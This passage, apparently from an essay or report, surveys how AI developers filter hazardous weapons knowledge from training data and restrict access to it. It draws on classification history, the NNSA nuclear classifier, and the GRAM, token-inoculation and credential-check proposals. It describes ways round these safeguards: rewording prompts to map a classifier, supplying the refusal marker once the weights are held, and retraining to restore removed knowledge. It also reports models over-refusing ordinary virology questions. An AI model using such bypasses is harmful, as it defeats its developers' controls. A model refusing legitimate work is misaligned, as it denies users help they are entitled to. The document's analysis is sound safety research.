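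Testing the finished model avoids the need to check every combination of documents, because training has already combined them. The tester only has to find out whether the model can do the dangerous thing. Livermore took the same approach when it gave physicists the public literature and waited to see what they designed, without trying to list every combination of papers. Testers should let the model reason at length and use the tools its users will have, because a model that fails to combine two facts in an instant answer may succeed when it can work through the problem.

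Model tests have their own gaps. Testers must know what to ask, so they are likely to miss a danger that nobody has thought of. A good test of a secret method can itself be sensitive. A failed answer proves little if the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the knowledge. The results also arrive after the developer has paid for training and faces pressure to release the model with some other safeguard. Testing smaller models first would reduce that cost, but larger models may make inferences that smaller ones cannot.

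Phillips's argument for guarding plutonium holds whether a weapon design comes from a spy, a student or a chatbot. Zhang and Henderson draw a similar lesson from Phillips and Morland. Controlling materials is probably the strongest response for nuclear weapons, because the essential materials are scarce and hard to produce. It is weaker in biology, where organisms reproduce and much of the equipment is ordinary. It does not help against a flaw in a cipher, because knowledge of the flaw is nearly all an attacker needs, and the remedy is to replace the cipher.

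### How to tell that too many pieces remain

A filtered model may answer questions about a removed subject correctly because the filter missed some documents, or because the questions are easy to guess, as some of EleutherAI's multiple-choice questions were. An experiment has to rule out such explanations to show that the model worked out the answers by combining harmless pieces of information.

One way to test whether models can infer a fact from scattered hints is to choose a harmless fact that many documents hint at, remove every document that states it, and then train several models on corpora that contain all, half, a tenth or none of the hints. Similar text should replace the removed hints, so that the models differ only in the hints they saw. If accuracy on the hidden fact falls as the hints disappear, the model was inferring it. If accuracy stays the same, the experimenters probably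 missed a document that states the fact, or the question was too easy. The shuffled-name baseline from *Connecting the Dots* would help detect guessing.

The results would be most worrying if larger models needed fewer hints, or if models could reconstruct a multi-step procedure rather than just name something familiar. A developer would also want to know whether the recovered knowledge is useful. A model that infers that a method exists but gets half the details wrong reveals less than one that can correct a user's failed attempt.

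For a real hazardous subject, the comparison would need a third model, trained on a corpus that also excludes the neighbouring subjects. If the ordinary filtered model performs a dangerous task much better than this third model, and careful searches find no missed documents that explain the difference, that would be good evidence that the ordinary filter left too many pieces in the corpus. It would also be a reason to look for the few neighbouring topics that matter most. If the two models do equally badly, the wider filter is removing harmless text without further reducing the model's ability to do the task.

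## Who draws up the list, who can see it and how errors are corrected

A developer has to list the topics that matter most so that staff can build a filter and others can check it. Anyone who obtains a precise list learns which parts of a vast literature are worth reading. But if the developer keeps the list secret, outsiders cannot find its mistakes. Agencies that write classification guides face the same dilemma, and governments have set up several procedures for correcting decisions that the public cannot see.

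### Lists that give secrets away

If a classification guide lists a weakness in an aircraft's radar as Top Secret, a foreign engineer who reads the entry learns that the weakness exists, even though the guide doesn't describe it. Agencies therefore classify many of their technical guides. As a result, a historian without a clearance can't tell whether an entry still makes sense.

Agencies sometimes keep the procedures around a list secret too. In 2002 the Air Force and the National Archives signed a memorandum on how reviewers would search the open shelves for records that agencies had released by mistake. They classified it Secret to protect intelligence sources and methods. The CIA also had a classified agreement with the Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that by 2006 all three organisations accepted that they should never have classified these agreements. After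 the Office's audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many.

The auditors warned that withdrawing a record sometimes increased the potential damage by drawing attention to it. A researcher who had already copied the record, for example, would know to read it again.

The CIA tried to avoid this by withdrawing unclassified records as decoys. It withdrew 3,147 records from 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files. Its reviewers had first picked out about half of these, and the rest were unclassified records added later. After a closer look at the first half, the agency proposed to keep fewer than 1 percent secret in full and 68 percent in part, and to release the others, but it withdrew them all. By its own assessment, only about a third of the 3,147 records held any secrets, though the auditors later accepted half of the withdrawn records they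 sampled. The agency had also considered withholding all 55 boxes.

The decoys were records without secrets, withdrawn to mislead spies, but they also misled the archivists, who assumed that every withdrawn record contained secrets. As a result, the auditors could not tell how the archivists had handled public requests for the decoys.

A developer could disguise its list in the same way, by removing harmless documents along with the hazardous ones, but this would be deliberate overfiltering. The developer also has less to hide, because most of the removed text stays public. A leaked list would mainly give an adversary the selection itself, which Quist would treat as new information. A list of 200 papers chosen from several million would save the adversary a lot of reading, while a rule to remove all proteins from viruses that infect humans would save almost none, because anyone could guess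 that such viruses are a concern. Developers can therefore publish broad category rules at little risk. Narrow lists are riskier to publish, although they depend most on judgements that outside experts would want to check.

Keeping the list secret may not fully protect it. If a developer releases both a filtered and an unfiltered model, anyone can ask both the same questions and see where the answers differ. If a text classifier screens conversations, users can also reword a question and note which versions it blocks. Either method should reveal the subjects on the list more easily than particular documents.

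### Published word lists and proxy tests

Some filters are easy to make public. *Position* mentions an older method for removing adult websites, which counts "dirty words" on each page. If the developer publishes the word list, anyone can run it over a web corpus and count the harmless pages it removes. Publishing obscenities reveals no secrets, but publishing a list of weapons terms might, depending on who compiled it. EleutherAI's blocklist came from published papers, so someone with the same papers could produce a similar list. A list compiled by weapons scientists would also reflect what they had learned in secret work.

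The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test used in most filtering experiments on weapons knowledge, is a compromise between publishing the list and hiding it. Its creators removed sensitive items before publishing the questions. Because the questions are public, different groups can compare their methods on the same test, and EleutherAI was able to find and repair flaws that could have survived for years in a secret test.

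WMDP's creators deliberately left out the knowledge that matters most, so nobody outside government can say how well a WMDP score predicts whether a model has it. The Anthropic and EleutherAI groups also used WMDP both to develop a filter and to test the filtered model. If WMDP's creators overlooked a dangerous subject, the filter could miss it and the test would not reveal the gap.

### A nuclear text classifier built with a government agency

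In the United States, people who work for the government know most about which nuclear information is dangerous, but they are not allowed to share it. To work around this, Anthropic built a text classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and the department's national laboratories. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It screens conversations with Claude, not training data, but filtering nuclear text out of training data would raise many of the same difficulties.

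NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators at a classification level that the company's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a text classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

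Artificial prompts were necessary because the agency could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the agency.

In the preliminary test, the text classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones and classified 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8 percent of the total. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the false alarm rate matters much more in use than in this test. The test was too small to measure that rate well. If it had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 80.

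The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

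The arrangement gave Anthropic access to expertise it could not have hired. But the company cannot know whether the agency left out an indicator because it was too secret to share, and the public cannot see the indicators. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. That would let more companies build such classifiers, but outside critics still would not have the list of indicators.

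Checking a training-data filter would be easier in one respect, because web pages contain no private conversations with customers. A developer could give the agency a sample of the text that the filter had kept, and staff with clearances could look for hazardous material it had missed. Secrecy would still be an obstacle, because the developer would learn something about what the government considers sensitive from each document the staff marked for removal.

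### How classification corrects itself

The American rules provide for correcting secrecy decisions that were wrong from the start and those that become wrong with time. The remedy that takes the least work is automatic expiry, under which a record loses its protection at twenty-five years even if no agency has read it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the 1995 order that introduced this rule was meant to have agencies review records only where the risk justified it, with the understanding that some real secrets would get out. Most information does less harm after twenty-five years, and agencies could exempt whole series of their most sensitive files. Agencies declassified more than a billion pages in a little over ten years, almost four times as many as in the previous fifteen.

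The Air Force updated its declassification guide several times while searching the open shelves, and each version allowed more information to be released. Many of its withdrawals that the auditors judged inappropriate concerned information that the newest version had declassified, so the reviewers may have applied an earlier version correctly.

Employees can challenge markings internally, and outsiders whose requests for declassification fail can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. From 1996 to about 2016 the panel decided on 2,407 documents, according to the National Archives' *Open Government Plan 2016*. It released more material from three-quarters of them, 694 in full (29 percent) and 1,108 in part (46 percent), and upheld the agency's decision on the other 605.

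That three-quarters figure may overstate how often agencies wrongly withhold documents, because requesters, like employees who challenge markings, choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose agencies withhold 1,000 documents, 100 of them wrongly. If requesters appeal 60 of the wrong decisions and 20 of the 900 right ones, the panel will overturn 75 percent of the decisions it hears, although agencies were wrong only 10 percent of the time.

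The panel's reversal figure also includes documents from which it released only one extra sentence. The panel may decide years after the agency did, when information that was once dangerous has become harmless. Selection can also lower the rate, because agencies release the most obviously harmless documents themselves before a case reaches the panel. The record is good evidence that a second, independent reader often finds something to release, but it is weak evidence of the error rate in all classified documents.

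The Information Security Oversight Office also checks agencies' declassification reviews by sampling them. Its inspectors look for records in which reviewers overlooked another agency's secrets, claimed an exemption they did not have, or sent the record to an agency with no right to withhold it. Average scores rose from the high 70s to the high 90s after the programme began in 2008. Regular checks can thus improve routine work, but inspectors who look for these three errors will not notice if the guide is too broad.

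### What the same corrections would do for a filter

When a developer corrects its filter specification, every model it has already trained keeps the old gaps. The correction normally takes effect only with the next pretraining run, and new versions of a commercial model do not always involve one.

| | In state classification | For a training-data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The record loses its protection unless the agency exempts it | Staff must renew each entry before the next pretraining run |
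| Review of the guide | At least every five years | Before each reuse of the filter |
| Internal challenge | An employee disputes a marking | An employee disputes an entry or a removed document |
| Outside appeal | A panel can release the document | A panel can restore the text to the next corpus |

Automatic expiry works less well for filters than for state secrets. A plan for moving troops stops mattering after the war, but a method for altering a virus may stay dangerous for decades, or even become more dangerous as laboratory equipment gets cheaper. When a filter entry expires, the developer should therefore review it rather than restore the text automatically. Staff who fear blame would probably renew every entry, much as officials overclassify, unless the developer required them to write down the harm they expected.

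To challenge a filter's decisions internally, employees need a record of what it removed, with each document's score and the version of the specification used. Without one, an employee who suspects that a filter is discarding toxicology papers has no way to find out. The record would be small compared with the corpus, but it would be an index of hazardous documents, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

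Outside appeals are harder to arrange, because users do not know what is missing. A journal could ask whether a developer had removed its articles, but an attacker could use the same kind of request to learn what was removed, one article at a time. It would be safer to have a small panel of outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and read random samples of the removed text. Random samples would also let the panel estimate an error rate, which the government's appeals panel cannot do. The panel would need members who work in the affected fields, since an expert only in weapons may not recognize which removed text vaccine researchers need.

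### Filters as tools for censors

A filter removes whatever material its specification describes, whether it concerns a weapon or a political scandal. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make this objection in *Position*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. They argue that methods for making models safe are also becoming better tools for censors. They define misuse as applying these methods in violation of human rights, such as free expression and access to information, or to serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decisions.

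Their main evidence comes from China. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report on how Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The country's internet regulator reportedly also requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

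A state can also affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so much influence over the text available in that script.

These examples show that governments use filters for censorship, but not that research on weapons filtering helped them. A government can write a list of forbidden names without advice from biosecurity researchers, or ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Better methods mainly make censorship more precise. A token-level filter that can remove a medical aside from a history of Syria could also remove a sentence about a massacre and leave the rest.

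Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They write that criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily without safeguards, and they cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty safeguards. A developer that refuses to filter also makes a decision for other people. If someone uses its model to make a poison, the victims had no more say in that decision than users of a censored model have in the decision to censor it.

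Some libertarians reply that nobody requires Microsoft to check what people write in Word. Ball and Hackemann report this argument without adopting it. The comparison is weak for weapons, because an AI model can explain to a user why an experiment failed and Word can't. It is stronger for political or religious writing, where a reader mainly gains an opinion.

The practical disagreement is over whether outsiders can keep a weapons filter limited to weapons. Ball and Hackemann suggest giving independent auditors access to developers' policies and data, and building public tests that detect suppressed information without the developer's help. Public tests are useful for the dilemma about secret lists because testing what a model knows about elections, protests and corporate scandals reveals nothing about weapons. Anyone can therefore check that a secret weapons list has not been extended to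 politics. Auditors with access to the list would still have to judge whether its weapons entries are reasonable.

Auditors offer less protection if the government itself abuses the list. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but might protect a company that chose to manipulate its own models. A secret request from an agency to a willing company could be hard to place in either category.

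### The National Security Agency and academic cryptographers

The NSA's attempt to restrict open research in cryptography shows that a secret list of forbidden subjects can fail even with researchers who are willing to respect it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published ideas that became the basis of modern cryptography. The agency regarded their technique as classified, although it acknowledged that they had worked it out without seeing secret material. Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the agency which areas of research to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

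In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its next symposium might break the law on arms exports. The writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted alone. The symposium went ahead, and Hellman presented his students' work himself to reduce their legal risk.

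After a Wisconsin university applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist there, to keep the invention secret or risk two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the office gave no reasons or end date and did not say whether he could appeal. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

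A study group of academics and the agency's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain its objections "to the extent feasible", and a dissatisfied author could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the agency's objections nor the committee's findings would bind the author. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought voluntary review might become compulsory.

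By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a 1989 news report, puts the approval rate at about 93 percent. It also reports that someone sent a paper to computer sites despite the agency's objections, which shows the limits of the system. Inman later recalled that voluntary review lasted about a decade before the growing number of uses for cryptography overwhelmed it.

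The agency's experts also missed the most important case. They approved a grant application from Ron Rivest, and he used some of the money to develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods. According to an internal history, the proposal was too general for the reviewers to spot the threat. If specialists reading a few dozen documents a year can miss such a case, a filter's labellers will probably miss things too. Biology lacks the advantages that Wallerstein thought made cryptography unusually easy to review: a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the subject.

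In late 2026 the agency intervened again, after researchers testing unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA asked the companies to pause such research. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all done so, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). VandeHei (2026) writes in Axios, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that it is unclear whether all of them complied.

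Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI do not mention a pause in the joint statement they published on 5 December. They write that they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies and the government had to warn people without helping attackers, which is the same dilemma that a secret list poses. Their joint statement names no algorithm, but it says that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. An attacker can infer from this that they should look for the weaknesses in the older methods. The warning was probably still worth giving, because defenders also learn from it what to adopt instead.

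According to the Reuters sources, the NSA is considering further rules under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the cooperation on encryption sensible.

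Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

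The earlier dispute partly supports Goldwasser's distinction. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared in the 1970s, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. He had since become as worried as Hellman about weak security in private computer systems. He said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government.

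## Restricting access instead of removing knowledge

If the US government requires clearances for sensitive cryptography research, approved researchers will still be able to read the findings. An ordinary training-data filter, by contrast, leaves the same gaps in the model for every user. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to keep hazardous knowledge in a model and control who can use it. Governments have long experience with this kind of access control and its drawbacks.

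### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

*Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 executive order, requires people to have both a clearance and a need-to-know, which depends on their current task. According to the IT Law Wiki, agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers, former presidents and vice presidents, and some of their appointees.

Compartments narrow access further. An agency can give a programme its own list of approved readers, so that even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval. If one reader is a spy, the damage should be limited to the compartments that person could access.

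The drawback is that someone who could use the information may not be on the list, and may not know there is anything to ask for. According to the Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy*, need-to-know assumes an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and "excessive compartmentation", and that officials risked penalties only for sharing too much. It wanted agencies to reward sharing and to connect their information through a network that crossed departments.

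A former CIA officer disputed this criticism in the Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, arguing that spy agencies restrict their reports out of a rational concern for their sources, whom the reports tend to reveal. The failures before the September 2001 attacks are also hard to blame on one rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission's staff called it an oversimplification when Attorney General John Ashcroft attributed the failures to Justice Department memoranda from 1995.

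### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 American officials tried to apply need-to-know to unclassified biology. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

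The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board had no power over the journals. That autumn it recommended that they publish the conclusions without the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. It also wanted the government to find a secure way to give those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need. The journals agreed to consider leaving out the details only if such a way existed, according to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

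The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) sets out what officials would have had to settle:

- who would store the restricted details
- how to assess researchers who asked for them, now and in future
- what would stop readers from passing them on, or publishing work that revealed them
- how to send them across borders

American export rules exempt fundamental research that scientists share freely, but researchers who accept limits on publication can lose the exemption, as the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains. Restricting the details of the H5N1 research might therefore have made it harder to send them to the foreign health officials who needed them. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that people also cited Dutch export rules as an obstacle.

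In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting preferred full publication of the H5N1 research. They recognised that restricted access would be difficult to set up quickly, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). There was also a danger that countries would stop sharing virus samples. An international agreement links access to samples with a share in the benefits of the research, and countries that supplied samples might object to restrictions on the results.

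When the board met again in March, officials said they had still not found a mechanism. The board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after further revision. CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* notes that the papers appeared in May and June.

The missing mechanism was one of several reasons. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. One author had also clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper could directly enable misuse. In *One Study, Two Paths* (2012),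 board member Ken Berns said that redaction had also failed because there was no good international way to pass on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

The case is weak evidence that restricted access can never work for science, because officials had only a few months and were trying to restrict papers already on their way to publication. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the difficulties, and suggested the system that vets scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens as a possible model.

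But the idea made little progress afterwards. Although both sides of the board had agreed that a mechanism was critically needed, the board's November report left the design to others. *Nature* decided that in future it would neither redact key findings nor send them only to selected readers. According to the National Academies, the journal's editor, Philip Campbell, later asked how details sent to a university or public health laboratory could stay confidential.

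American policy instead turned to reviewing experiments before agencies funded them. In its first review, the National Institutes of Health examined 785 projects involving listed pathogens and toxins and designated 10 as research of concern. Epstein describes a 2013 framework for funding H5N1 research that required scientists to expect to share the results broadly. Experiments whose results had to stay restricted were therefore ineligible.

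### A model with removable subjects

A company that hosts its own model can avoid some of these problems, because the knowledge stays on its servers and the company can close the accounts of users who misuse that knowledge. But the company still needs a way to give some users knowledge that it withholds from others.

The most direct way to restrict access is to train several models on differently filtered data, which is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one model with removable parts instead. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is related to selective gradient masking, but it keeps a separate part for each subject and can switch that part back on.

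In each layer of the model, GRAM keeps the usual block of processing units as the core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is a switch, set to 1 to use a module or 0 to leave it out.

Training follows the labels on the text:

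1. For virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. Training always adjusts the module, but adjusts the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
2. For general text, training adjusts the core. Some of the time it also switches on and adjusts a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
3. After training, the developer chooses which modules to switch on for each user.

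The first step is meant to put most of the specialist knowledge in the module. Blocking all changes to the core would separate the subjects more strictly, but the model would learn the specialist subject less well.

Roland and colleagues, several of them at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, tested this on a model with 800 million parameters. They trained the core on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, scientific papers and computer code. They used about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp is harmless but rare, which made it a convenient stand-in for specialist or private code.

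They scored each version by the share of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means no loss of ability, and 0 means complete removal. GRAM scored roughly the same as separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects left on and on the subjects switched off. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five combinations of subjects, whereas GRAM needed one. Because GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off separately, it could in principle offer 16 combinations. Switching on all four did not weaken its performance on virology.

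The group then retrained each version on about half a million tokens from the missing subjects. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, lost most of its effect. The attack was mild compared with EleutherAI's, which retrained filtered models on about 600 times as much text.

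GRAM had a clearer advantage when the group labelled only half of the training data. Filtering treated unlabelled text as harmless, so the filtered model learned from it as usual and scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects. GRAM trained every part of the model on the unlabelled text and scored 0.60 with the restricted modules turned off. This is probably because, as with selective gradient masking, unlabelled virology text mostly trains the part of the model that already specialises in virology.

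Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core can predict, so its score of 0.60 may look high for a subject that is supposed to be missing. The score doesn't measure whether a model could help with a dangerous task, and the group did not test that.

In a final experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only the virology module switched on. As size increased, models trained with either GRAM or filtering fell further behind an ordinary model on the missing subjects, with little loss elsewhere. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high, which the researchers attribute to the training settings.

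A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. It trains the core on filtered text, then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. Adapters worked less well when the researchers combined several, and, like filtering, they were weak when labels were missing. A developer with good labels and only one restricted subject might prefer them.

Both methods require the developer to decide where one subject ends and another begins. If vaccine design and weapons work depend on the same biology, a switch cannot separate them. The group also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

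### Marking hazardous sentences

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge throughout the model and teaching the model when to refuse. The method, token inoculation, is applied after a model's main training.

First they used a program to score every sentence in a sample of the WMDP biology papers against two sets of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and the other about clinical medicine. They put a special marker before each sentence that was close enough to the first set, which was about 40 percent of the sentences. They then trained the model further on the marked papers and some Wikipedia text.

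Next they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed just before each correct answer. They also included 500 of the same questions without the marker, paired with refusals, and about 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations. The model learned to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. In normal use the company's server never supplies the marker.

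The table gives results for the main test model, Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures come from multiple-choice tests, and the other three come from a version of the experiment in which the model had to write its own answers.

| | Hazardous questions right | General score | Hazardous questions refused | Ordinary virology questions refused | Hazardous answers with usable detail |
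|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 13.8% |

Token inoculation kept much more general ability than ordinary refusal training, but it let through about twice as many answers with usable hazardous detail. It still refused nearly a third of the ordinary virology questions, which would frustrate medical students. Results from ordinary refusal training varied widely between runs, so their average is an unreliable guide to how well a careful developer could do. With RMU, the model rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, some of which still contained dangerous detail.

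Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the hazardous subject. They measure precision as

1 − (share of ordinary virology questions refused) / (share of hazardous questions refused).

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. Based on the table, token inoculation scores 0.66 and ordinary refusal training scores 0.49.

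To test the claim, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning examples from 30 to 100 percent. Models that could answer more of the hazardous questions with the marker present also tended to refuse more precisely without it. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 24 runs, so knowledge explained only part of the difference. Every run started from a model already trained on the hazardous papers, so the experiment shows the effect of teaching such a model right or wrong answers, not the effect of never teaching a model the subject.

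Rathi and Radford's medical experiment seems to contradict the claim, because the model trained with token removal learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered one, but the two results may be compatible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a filtered model can recognise medicine as a subject it has barely seen, which is enough to refuse the whole subject. Filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may therefore be enough for a model that refuses all virology questions, but one that has to answer most of them and refuse a few probably needs to know the subject.

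### Verifying who is asking

With token inoculation, refusal depends only on the question, although the right response often depends on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but an attacker might ask it as one of several innocent-looking questions whose answers together explain how to evade the immune system.

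Wybitul's proposal starts with a short list of risk categories, such as advanced virology. A program would classify each answer the model produces, and if the answer fell into one of these categories, the system would check the user's credentials. Everyday questions would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, the user would need an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

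The system would show unverified users which credential they were missing. This would avoid part of the problem that the 9/11 Commission described because, unlike with an ordinary filter, users would at least learn that there is something to ask for. Verified users would get answers immediately, but the system would keep a record for later audits.

Institutional verification is a much weaker check than a security clearance. It shows where someone works, but not whether they are trustworthy or need the information for their current project. It also excludes people without the right employer, such as independent researchers, and may be slow for a doctor handling an outbreak at a small hospital. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy and unequal access, and presents the system as a framework to develop. The proposal includes no experimental results.

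The check on the model's answers could be a separate text classifier. Wybitul also suggests building it into the model as a specialist module, much like one in GRAM. The model would switch on its virology module when it needed that knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. Because the module supplying the knowledge would also trigger the check, an attacker would find it harder to disguise a virology answer. Nobody had shown that this worked in a large model when Wybitul proposed it. GRAM has since shown that modules can hold such subjects, but the developer, not the model, chooses which modules are on.

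A company could give the public a filtered model and verified users a full one without pretraining both from scratch. In one comparison, Roland and colleagues trained a filtered model, then continued training copies of it on the restricted subjects. This approach performed similarly to GRAM for the same total training compute, but it required running a separate model for each combination of subjects.

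### Hosted models and published weights

All four approaches depend on the company's server to enforce the restriction, which no longer works once the developer publishes the weights.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered and full models | The server gives each user the right model | The developer publishes only the filtered model |
| GRAM | The server switches on modules for approved users | The developer removes restricted modules first |
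| Token inoculation | The server withholds the marker | Anyone can supply the marker |
| User verification | The server checks credentials | Anyone can remove the check |

If the developer publishes the weights, the first two approaches amount to ordinary filtering and carry the same risk that someone will retrain the model on the missing text. Trusted researchers also lose their special access. The developer could privately send them the virology module or the full model, but any of them could copy it. Campbell raised the same question about the university laboratory, and it is harder to answer for a model because a model can explain the restricted material as well as contain it.

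Token inoculation offers the least protection here. Lee and colleagues designed it for hosted models and exclude attackers who hold the weights. Typing the marker into a question does not help an attacker using a hosted model, and it slightly increased refusals in Lee and colleagues' tests. An attacker with the weights can put the marker at the start of the model's answer, where the server would have put it, and use the behaviour that fine-tuning taught.

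### Who would grant access

An American agency decides who may read its secrets. The company hosting a model is the obvious candidate to decide who may access the model's hazardous knowledge, since it already has its users' accounts and payment details. But it earns money from the customers it approves, and it may know little about virology laboratories. Wybitul proposes that outside firms that already verify identities do the checking. These firms can help confirm that a user works at a laboratory, but someone still has to decide which laboratories qualify.

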